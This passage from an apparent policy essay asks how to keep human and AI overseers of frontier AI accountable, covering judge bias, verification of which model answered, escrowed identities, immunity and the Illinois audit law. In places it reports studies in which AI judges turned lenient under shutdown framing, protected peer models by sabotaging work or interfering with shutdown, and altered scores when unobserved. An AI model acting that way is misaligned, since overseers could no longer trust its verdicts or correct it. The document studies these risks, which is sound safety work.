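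Instructions also affect how lenient AI judges are. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of models, instructions and settings. Each classified between 92.7% and 98.3% of answers correctly on a test with known answers. But replacing the shortest instructions with long, detailed ones cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. On ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

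The company that runs a model can also change which model responds to a request, or how well the model performs. In one of the security tests in Anthropic's system card, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced 95% of the valid responses to requests addressed to Fable 5.1, because safeguards had redirected them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* says that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could silently make the model perform worse if they detected that someone was using it to develop frontier AI. An evaluator who had used Fable 5 to check another company's AI research could therefore have received worse work without knowing it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the company had updated those safeguards by 11 June.

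### Where the pressure goes

The terms of the earlier model still apply, but most of them now describe the people around the AI overseer:

| Term | Human overseer | AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (a) | Someone traces a bad report to a person | Logs can link a verdict to a model and its settings, if the operator keeps them |
| Penalty (R) | The person loses work or reputation | The operator loses work or reputation |
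| Bribe or threat (B) | Someone offers or threatens the person | Someone offers or threatens the operator or the model's maker |
| Exposure (p) | A party with a stake can find the person in time | A party with a stake can find the operator in time, or is the operator |
| Cost of careful work (c) | Time and effort | Computing power and the operator's time |

A developer that runs its own AI overseer can try several sets of instructions and keep the one that produces the most favourable report, without having to bribe anyone. The leniency figures above suggest how much difference this could make. If an outside organisation such as METR runs the overseer, the developer has to put pressure on that organisation, and the AI system adds little protection against this.

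With AI oversight, the company that makes the overseer's model can also be a target or a source of pressure. The most capable models come from the developers that most need checking. An evaluator that rents a judge model from Anthropic to assess Anthropic's models depends on the company for both the judge and access to the models being assessed.

If the public knows exactly which model and instructions an overseer uses, outsiders can measure how often it is wrong. But the developer can then train its own model until the overseer approves of it, whether or not the model has become safer. A developer might even gain approval this way by accident. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text written by models related to the judge. The advantage was 19.3% on the study's measure when the model that wrote the text descended from the judge, 8.9% when the two came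 from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series of the same family. Many developers train on text that other models wrote, so they could gain such an advantage without knowing which model would be the judge.

Keeping the overseer's identity secret makes it harder for a developer to deliberately tune a model to it, but also stops outsiders from testing the overseer. Secrecy is also easier to lose with an AI system than with a pool of people, because a leaked name exposes only one peer reviewer, while a developer that identifies an AI overseer has identified every copy of it.

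### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Many early studies found that AI overseers face the same trade-off, but an AI judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or it may be guessing. A model that couldn't solve a problem will often have trouble telling which of two solutions is right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges that choose their own answers are favouring them or just guessing. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how often it preferred its own answer to a better one. Then they replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, with 16 models, about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically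 significant bias. Some judges still did, including a Google model that chose its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, about 23 percentage points more often than it chose another model's equally bad answer.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. That preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for set quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

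The researchers then labelled sets of similar quality as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges scored sets higher with the first label than with the second, by 0.43 points on average, regardless of the sets' true source. The first label also raised overall scores for research proposals but lowered their feasibility scores.

Authorship labels seem to matter less when there is a right answer. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which two coding agents graded 25 pieces of code and showed no meaningful preference for code attributed to their own company. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first of its models to do so since Claude Opus 4.7.

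Evidence on related models is also mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that most of Alibaba's Qwen models favoured others in their family when judging text about images. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a Qwen judge gained nothing from reading text written by an identical model.

The most worrying results come from models that check what they have just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on coding and computer tasks. Each model rated the same action either in a new conversation or in the one where it had taken the action. In one coding test, ratings made in a new conversation told a working piece of code from a faulty one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when the model rated its code in the same reply that contained it. In another test, models were five times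 more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from continuing the same conversation. Having a new copy of the model evaluate the action, with no record of who took it, would be easy and would avoid most of the bias. Human evaluators don't have this option because they can't forget having written something.

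### Do they go easy on other models?

Human evaluators may be lenient because they have friends at a developer. In some experiments, AI judges became lenient when a bad score would harm the model they were judging.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 answers were safe. The answers stayed the same, but the researchers sometimes added a sentence about the consequences of the scores. In one version, low scores would lead to retraining, and in another, to permanent shutdown. In a third, high scores would lead to the model being deployed to millions of users.

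All three judges tended to become more lenient. The largest drop in unsafe verdicts came from a DeepSeek model judging subtly harmful answers. It called 33.1% of them unsafe, but 23.3% when an extra sentence told it that a high score would lead to release. A careful judge should arguably be stricter before a release to millions of people. A search of the DeepSeek model's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences, so reading a judge's reasoning may not reveal why it was lenient.

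The overall pattern is less clear than that example suggests. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that count includes comparisons where nothing changed. Most shifts were only a few percentage points, and in a few cases judges became stricter. An operator can avoid the problem by not telling the judge what depends on its verdict, unless the judge can work that out from the material.

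*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, that had information about another model and how it had behaved towards them. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being asked to, for example by introducing errors into their work or interfering with a shutdown. The highest rate was 99%, and protection was more common when the other model had been cooperative.

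Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models assigned to grade another model did so accurately when humans appeared to be watching and altered the scores when they didn't. The researchers designed these situations to reveal the behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But they do show that a good record under observation isn't enough to establish that an AI overseer is reliable.

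### Does it matter if a model knows who is judging it?

There is much less evidence on this question. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) told models that either a human or an AI system was monitoring them. Their vocabulary became 22.2% more varied on average with an AI auditor, and the increase was two to three percentage points larger with a human observer. The difference between the two observers is small compared with the variation between runs. A change in vocabulary doesn't show that a model behaved more or less safely.

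Atla, a company that builds AI judges, designed a more direct test. The researchers would tell a model its judge's true identity, a false one or nothing, then check whether the model scored higher when told the truth. Atla described the plan but no results.

### Testing the overseer on planted cases

An operator can estimate h, the chance that an AI overseer reports a real danger, by planting test cases in its work, as forensic laboratories do with their examiners. An AI overseer can review thousands of test cases, whereas people are slow and may remember earlier tests. If h is 90%, a test with 20 dangerous cases has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 dangerous cases, the margin is about two points.

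*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) ran this kind of test on monitors from several companies and reported missed problems and false alarms separately. Outsiders could repeat such a test if they knew exactly which monitor to test. They would have to repeat it after every update, because a score applies only to the version tested.

A good score can overstate how useful an overseer is. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) argues that a monitor's value depends on the model it protects and the requests that model receives. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 900 of them without help. A monitor that flags 870 of those 900 and 30 of the other 100 catches 90% of all the harmful requests, but only 30% of the ones the model didn't refuse.

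Khullar and colleagues add that developers usually test monitors on fixed examples that other models or people wrote. These tests miss any bias that appears only when a model checks its own recent actions. Planted cases also cover only dangers that somebody thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which its new model read files outside its permitted area. Anthropic's automated audit had little coverage of very long tasks or of several agents working together.

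### Using several overseers from different makers

A second opinion from another company's model costs little, and using models from more than one company means no single company could change every overseer. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. For each of the 1,000 items in each test, 100 people had already given answers, and the majority answer counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

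effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the first set of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. The best member beat the panel on the other two sets. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

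*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that choosing judges from different model families didn't remove the shared errors. Both studies used general language tasks, so the numbers may differ for safety work. But *OSReward* (2026) found a shared bias in a task closer to monitoring. Judges from every family tended to accept unfinished computer tasks as complete, and across all judges this error was three times as common as rejecting finished tasks.

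Using several models from one company as overseers is probably a weaker check than using models from different companies. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Overseers from different companies make it harder for one company to change the result, but they protect much less against an error that all the models make.

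### Proving which model gave the verdict

An operator could claim that a strict, well-tested model had approved a system when a cheaper or more lenient one had reviewed it. Inference means running a model to get an answer, and provable inference is meant to prevent such false claims. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes Anthropic's commitment to build a prototype that could sign outputs so that others could trace them to a specific set of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds.

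In October 2026 Anthropic said it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its working systems come from particular weights. It had also begun signing all the text that its models process internally, and this signing has revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to get strong assurance without a strict mathematical proof.

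Strict proofs are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods can add hundreds of seconds to a query, and proposes a lighter one. Another approach uses secure features in computer chips, which can confirm that nobody has tampered with the software. This is faster but requires trusting the chip's maker.

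A perfect proof of which model ran would raise attribution for an AI overseer almost to 1, which is difficult to achieve with people. It would also have shown users when Opus 4.8 was answering in Fable 5.1's place. However, readers who know the weights still don't know what instructions the model received or what evidence it saw. An operator could also run a genuine overseer ten times and publish only the most favourable verdict. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposed separate records of who delegated a task, what the system produced and which model did the computing. The draft standard expired in September 2026.

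In principle, an operator could also prove that the same model judged every developer without revealing which model it was. Anthropic's prototype doesn't yet offer outsiders this kind of proof because it runs inside the company whose models they would want to check.

### Who answers for an AI overseer's mistake?

An AI overseer can't pay damages, lose a licence or appear before a parliamentary committee, so a person or organisation has to answer for its errors. The strongest candidate is the operator, meaning whoever chose the overseer, wrote its instructions and published its verdict. The operator could have tested the system first and decided how far to rely on it. If the model's maker had changed it without warning, the operator could seek compensation from the maker but would still have to answer to readers.

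The operator also needs someone who can recognise a mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly identified a three-year commitment as the main problem in a contract. The AI judge failed the answer because it hadn't mentioned a stray piece of punctuation. A human expert reviewed the verdict and overruled it. Without that review, the error would have become part of the agent's record.

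The judge's own explanation would be an unreliable way to investigate such an error, because its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, as Gupta and colleagues found. But if the operator has kept the exact model, instructions and evidence, investigators can rerun the judge with one detail changed at a time, which they can't do with a person.

This kind of accountability currently depends heavily on companies correcting themselves. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Anthropic's models, found that it had run some earlier tests with the wrong setting, and Anthropic disclosed the error. In June 2026, Anthropic also corrected its description of how it had graded one test of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders had no right to rerun these tests to look for further errors.

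Responsibility is easiest to assign for Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's safety report, because Anthropic made the reviewer, wrote its instructions, decided what it could read and published its opinion. If the review missed something important, Anthropic should answer for that, just as it would if an employee had written the review.

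## Which designs keep overseers accountable without exposing them?

No single design keeps overseers accountable without exposing them, but a combination can come close. Evaluators who work inside a developer have to use their own names, but other reviewers can recheck part of their work while a trusted body keeps the reviewers' names from the developer. Nobody appears to have tried this combination in AI. It would still fail if the developer could end the evaluators' access, or if someone captured the body that holds the names.

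In the earlier model, an overseer works honestly if a·d·R > p·B + c. A design can raise attribution (a), the chance of discovery (d) or the penalty (R), or it can lower exposure (p) or the bribe or threat (B). The last three columns of the table are judgements, based mostly on how the designs have worked outside AI.

| Design | Term it changes | Where tried | Pressure from a developer | Pressure from a government | Pressure from friends and colleagues |
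|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single long term | Lowers B | European Court of Human Rights | Good only if access lasts as long as the term | Removes the threat of non-renewal, but not of sanctions | Weak |
| Pooled pay with random assignment | Lowers B | Gujarat's pollution audits | Strong in a large pool | Weak if officials control the pool | Separates friendly pairs, but not a friendly profession |
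| Back-checks | Raise d | Gujarat's pollution audits | Strong if the checker sees the same evidence | Moderate if officials don't choose the checker | Weak if the checker shares the overseer's outlook |
| Unattributed panel votes | Lower B, since a briber can't confirm the vote | European Central Bank | Weak on a small team | Moderate | Weak, since the other members know |
| Delayed naming | Lowers p until the report is final | Medical journals | Good for outside testers, useless for embedded ones | Good until the name comes out | Weak |
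| Escrowed identity | Lowers p and keeps a high | Conference peer review | Good for outside testers, useless for embedded ones | Depends on who holds the names | Weak, and can hide friendships |
| Safe harbour | Lowers B | Software security research | Good against lawsuits and account bans | None | None |
| Immunity for IVOs | Lowers R | Proposed only | Little | None | None |
| Blurred response to reports | Lowers p | A clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh | Good if the regulator can afford extra inspections | None if the government makes the threat | Moderate |
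| Right to disclose redactions | Raises d | METR's work at Anthropic | Moderate | Weak | None |

The last column is the weakest because the inequality has no term for a shared outlook. An overseer who sincerely agrees with the developer isn't weighing a bribe against a penalty. Kalkar and colleagues say disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Choosing some back-checkers from outside the usual circle would probably help more than anonymity.

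### Putting a name in escrow

With an escrowed identity, a trusted body knows who the overseer is but withholds the name from the developer, the public or both. A July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes close to hiding names from the public. Developers would have to give the Commerce Department the lead assessor's name, email address and telephone number, but the published report could leave out personal information if disclosing it would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

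That would protect an assessor from angry strangers but not from the developer, which supplies the name. Protection from the developer needs a different arrangement, which can work only for people who never enter the developer's offices. They might test a released model through ordinary accounts, rerun a published test or review another overseer's file.

The agency that licenses overseers has power over their careers, so it would be safer to split the record between two bodies than to let the agency keep the names. One body could keep the reports, each under its writer's permanent code number, and the other could keep the list that links numbers to names, so that neither could identify a report's writer alone. The second body, which might be a court registry, should have no say over licences or fees. Outsiders could use the code numbers to follow an overseer's track record.

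To screen out conflicts of interest, the developer could give the name-holder a list of disqualifying employers and relationships, and the name-holder could exclude anyone who matched. The list would need a limit, or the developer could use it to exclude everyone except people friendly to it.

The scheme also needs fixed rules on when the holder opens the record and who sees it. If a back-check finds a serious error, the licensing agency should learn the overseer's name so it can investigate. A court might also order disclosure. Otherwise, the holder could publish the name after a set delay, once the developer has decided whether to release the model and hired its next overseer.

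Some overseers will want to be named sooner, for example to defend a report that the developer is attacking. They should be free to identify themselves, but only once the report is final. An overseer who can prove authorship before then can sell the verdict, just as a central banker who can reveal their vote can sell it.

Any such scheme should plan for a leak, because clerks can talk, as they could in Colombia, and software can fail, as it did at OpenReview. ICLR's response is a reasonable model. The holder would tell the overseer immediately, restore the last draft from before the leak and pass the unfinished work to someone else. Because AI evaluators are hard to replace, the holder should choose a replacement at the start. It should also announce the leak without repeating the name.

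Some leaks never become public, because a developer that has bought an overseer's name has good reason to hide the purchase. The holder of the list of overseers could add a few decoys, people who have agreed to pose as overseers. If someone from the developer approached a decoy, the holder would know that the list had leaked. Overseers should also have to report any such approach, and the developer should face a penalty for making one even if the overseer refuses.

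Escrow protects the person who wrote a report only if enough other people could have written it. The "traceable but hard to reach" overseer in the earlier example faces expected blame of 27 and stays honest as long as exposure is below about 0.37. If the developer knows that one of three equally likely people wrote the report, a guess is right a third of the time, which is just low enough. With two candidates, exposure is 0.5 and the overseer gives in.

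Even three may be too few, because a developer could refuse future access to all three instead of guessing, and would lose little by doing so. Bribing all three would cost three times as much as bribing one and give three people a chance to report it. In a small field, escrow therefore works better against bribes than against threats.

### A safe harbour for testers

Legal protection makes being identified less risky, so it can help overseers who can't stay anonymous. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes one form of it, mainly for outside researchers who test released models. Developers' terms of service often forbid what these tests require, such as trying to get a model to produce harmful instructions.

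Longpre and colleagues propose legal and technical protections for people who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing faults. Developers would promise not to sue these people or suspend their accounts. To keep developers from protecting only the researchers they like, independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, or suspended researchers could have access to an independent appeal.

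A safe harbour lowers B without excusing bad work. It does not protect researchers who steal users' data, and those who publish a careless result still damage their reputations. It could also be combined with escrow, where a university vouches for an account without telling the developer whose it is, but can identify the researcher later if the account is misused.

But the promise is voluntary, and a developer could withdraw it before the next round of tests. It also gives nobody a right of access, so METR could be fully protected from lawsuits by Anthropic and still lose its desks there.

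### Immunity, and whom it protects

The Great American AI Act, the federal draft from June 2026, would instead give independent verification organisations (IVOs) immunity from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

The FRONTIER Act, which the June draft's lead sponsor introduced a month later, spells out a similar immunity. The immunity covers claims for losses from a catastrophe involving a model that a licensed IVO has assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct. If an IVO knowingly cleared a dangerous model that then caused $5 billion of damage to computer systems without hurting anyone, the systems' owners couldn't sue the IVO.

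Injured people would also struggle to use the exception. They would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, but they couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the court had ruled on any early request to dismiss the case. The public would see only a redacted version of the assessment, and the department's copy would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

The main objection to immunity is that it removes accountability. In the model, it lowers R, the penalty for a false all-clear. Random assignment cut the temptation in the earlier example to 20, below the expected blame of 30. If lawsuits made up half the penalty, immunity would reduce the expected blame to 15, below the temptation, and the overseer would no longer do honest work.

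Immunity would be easier to defend if it also lowered B by protecting IVOs from developers. But the bill's immunity covers losses from a catastrophe, so it apparently wouldn't apply if a developer sued an IVO for delaying a release with a false warning or for disclosing trade secrets. The bill therefore protects IVOs from lawsuits by people a bad report might harm, but not from lawsuits by the developer, which might want such a report.

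There is still a serious case for giving evaluators some immunity from liability. A single catastrophe could cause losses far larger than an evaluator's assets. Once a claim is big enough to bankrupt a small organisation, a bigger one deters it no further, but the risk could keep careful groups out of the field. A cap on damages, perhaps at several times the evaluator's fee, would keep some of the penalty without putting the organisation's survival at risk in every assessment.

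The FRONTIER Act would also create a substitute penalty by requiring the department to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. The penalty directly punishes false all-clears, but it may also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable problem so that they can point to a warning later.

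Overseers might also want whistleblower protection. The June draft would forbid AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law. An individual evaluator working as a contractor might qualify, but the summary lists remedies such as reinstatement and double back pay only for employees. Neither remedy would help an organisation that had lost its access.

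### Blurring the response to a warning

Chassang and Padró i Miquel showed that a regulator can get more warnings by sometimes inspecting when it has received none.

Suppose an overseer has found a dangerous fault, and keeping quiet would cause it discomfort equal to 10. The developer threatens retaliation that would harm the overseer by 40 on the same scale if an inspection follows. The regulator inspects after 80% of warnings and never inspects without one. The expected harm from sending a warning is therefore 32, which is more than the discomfort of keeping quiet, so the overseer keeps quiet. The developer loses nothing by making the threat, because without warnings there are no inspections and it never has to retaliate.

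Now suppose the regulator also inspects 60% of the developers nobody has complained about. A warning then raises the chance of retaliation only from 60% to 80%, an expected loss of 8, so the overseer speaks up. The threat also becomes harder for the developer to keep credible, because it would have to punish overseers after 60% of the periods in which they stayed silent and would gain nothing by doing so.

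The drawback is that the regulator must inspect many developers that have done nothing wrong. It can start smaller, by inspecting after 20% of warnings and in 15% of other cases. The ratio between the two rates is the same as before, so an inspection is no stronger a sign that someone sent a warning. If warnings start to arrive, the regulator can raise both rates together. It shouldn't treat an absence of warnings as reassuring, since overseers may be too frightened to report a problem.

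Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related method in a field experiment, surveying workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint no longer proved that the worker had made one. Reports of physical and sexual harassment were more than three times as common with this method as with direct questioning. The manufacturer had far more workers than a frontier developer has evaluators, so each person was easier to hide.

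The FRONTIER Act could support this approach by letting the department order an extra assessment at any time, including to validate earlier findings. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a similar power in the June draft. If officials chose some of these assessments at random, an unexpected one wouldn't prove that anyone had complained, and these visits would also serve as back-checks. Inspectors would also have to examine several subjects each time so their questions didn't point to one evaluator.

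### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois will be an early test of how these designs fit a real law. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a yearly audit of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor will check whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the Act's other disclosure rules, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe.

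In such an audit in 2028, the developer would choose and pay the auditor. The auditor would have to be competent and financially independent, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings.

The Act would let a careful developer go further. The developer could ask an outside body to draw a firm by lot from a list of competent ones, and then sign the contract itself. A separate name-holder could draw three reviewers from other organisations, after checking them for conflicts of interest and security risks. The developer would then know the firm and its lead auditor, the name-holder would know the reviewers, and the public might not know any of them.

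Once they begin work, the auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security reasons, the developer can restrict notes and copies and can make the auditors read the material on its premises, so it knows who each of them is. It shouldn't be able to edit or destroy their notes, so the two sides could agree to seal a copy at the end of each week.

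The auditors also interview employees, and should keep managers from learning who said what. The Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside auditors. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations, which may cover some of what employees tell auditors. The AI law doesn't protect the auditors themselves, because they don't count as employees under it.

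Suppose the auditors find that the developer used a new model widely inside the company for six weeks before finishing the risk review its framework required. The developer replies that the model was a minor update and needed no new review. The auditors have to report "material deviations", so the developer presses them to call this one immaterial. The Act has no procedure for settling the disagreement, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to give way.

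Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company respond in writing and that a panel that took no part in the original work examine disputed findings. Unresolved disagreements would stay visible in the record. In the Illinois audit, the three reviewers could serve as this panel. They would read the sealed file in a secure room run by the name-holder and vote on whether the deviation was material.

The developer and the auditors would see the vote and the reviewers' code numbers, but not the reviewers' names. Hiding the names from the auditors matters too, because reviewers may be friends with the auditors or hope to work for the auditors' firm. The name-holder could also remove the auditors' names from the file, though reviewers would probably recognise the firm because the field is so small.

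The developer has 30 days after receiving the final report to publish a redacted copy and its own summary of the findings. The report has to list everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor has to sign it. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. None of these grounds clearly covers an ordinary auditor's name, so the public will usually learn who did the audit.

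The public may learn less about the findings. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction, but the state agency and the attorney general, like the public, are entitled only to a redacted copy, even if they ask for the report. If the developer redacted the six-week delay as a trade secret, the agency and the attorney general would struggle to tell whether that claim was valid. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, federal officials could read the full assessment, and the department would have 30 days to rule on a disputed redaction.

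The Illinois Act doesn't give auditors a right to say whether they agree with a redaction, and the developer can require them to keep quiet. Auditors would need to get that right written into their contract before starting work. The published report should also include the reviewers' vote. A year later, after the developer has hired its next auditor, whoever holds the reviewers' names could reveal them.

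This version of the audit leaves the lead auditor exposed from the first day. The lottery makes it harder for the developer to offer next year's contract as a reward, and the reviewers make it more likely that someone will discover a false report. The developer cannot reach the reviewers while their votes can still change. But every protection beyond the Act's rules depends on the developer's consent, and the companies where these protections are most needed are the least likely to agree to them.

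### When the developer ends the access

The lottery and the reviewers wouldn't help an auditor whom the developer dismissed. Illinois can fine a developer for failing to have an audit, but only up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The Act also doesn't prohibit a developer from dismissing an auditor partway through an audit and hiring another.

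The FRONTIER Act has stronger penalties. A developer that denied an IVO the access it needed would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so thirty days of refusal could cost up to $30 million. A developer with a major release at stake might still decide to pay the fines rather than grant access.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* provides some evidence on how much it matters who controls access. It examined who designed the tests and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access in twelve African AI evaluation projects. It found that evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. The sample was small, and the paper's own framework determined what counted as independence, but the finding fits METR's experience of depending on developers' goodwill.

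Financial auditing has disclosure rules that make it harder for a company to dismiss its auditor quietly. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements between them. The former auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would let a dismissed evaluator tell the public about a dispute, even if it couldn't reveal the evidence.

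Developers would also gain less from withholding evidence if doing so couldn't lead to a pass. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding. An evaluator that lost access could then publish an unfinished assessment and list what it couldn't check. The unfinished assessment would embarrass the developer only if customers, insurers or regulators treated it as a reason for caution.

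### When someone captures the supervising body

Moving power from the developer to a supervisor makes the supervisor a new target for pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single Commerce Department official, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license IVOs, revoke their licences, order extra assessments, rule on redactions and receive the lead assessors' names. An administration that wanted a domestic company cleared could pressure every IVO in the country through that one office.

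The bill has some safeguards. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, and Congress's audit agency would report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. But the bill doesn't require the agency to examine whether they were independent of the government.

Kalkar and colleagues note that the supervising body needn't be part of the government. They point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, and suggest that a body outside government might be better protected from political change and budget cuts. But it would still need money and expert staff, and the AI industry has plenty of both, so taking the body out of government would lower the risk of political capture but could raise the risk of industry capture.

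Illinois's agency is less exposed to capture because it neither licenses nor assigns auditors, but this also leaves the developer in charge of the audit. Illinois also can't fully protect its audit requirement from federal preemption. The June federal draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would probably affect most.

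Keeping the names and the reports in separate bodies helps only if different people control those bodies. If each had a 10% chance of capture and the risks were independent, the chance of both being captured would be 1%. If the same president could dismiss the heads of both, that chance would be much closer to 10%. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, two federal agencies would probably offer little more protection than one. A court registry and a non-profit would be harder to capture together.

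Whenever the body that holds overseers' names opens a record, it should publish the date and the legal reason, but not the name. A sudden increase in these notices would warn overseers that someone was looking for them. The notices wouldn't reveal a holder that passed on names secretly, although decoy records might.

If a government did capture both bodies, escrow would endanger overseers by hiding them from the public but not from the people with the most power over them, as in Peru. An overseer under pressure from those people may be safer if the public knows who they are, so the rules should let overseers reveal the pressure and their own name at any time, even before the report is final. The name-holder would then have to assign someone else to finish the work, because the developer could learn the overseer's identity.
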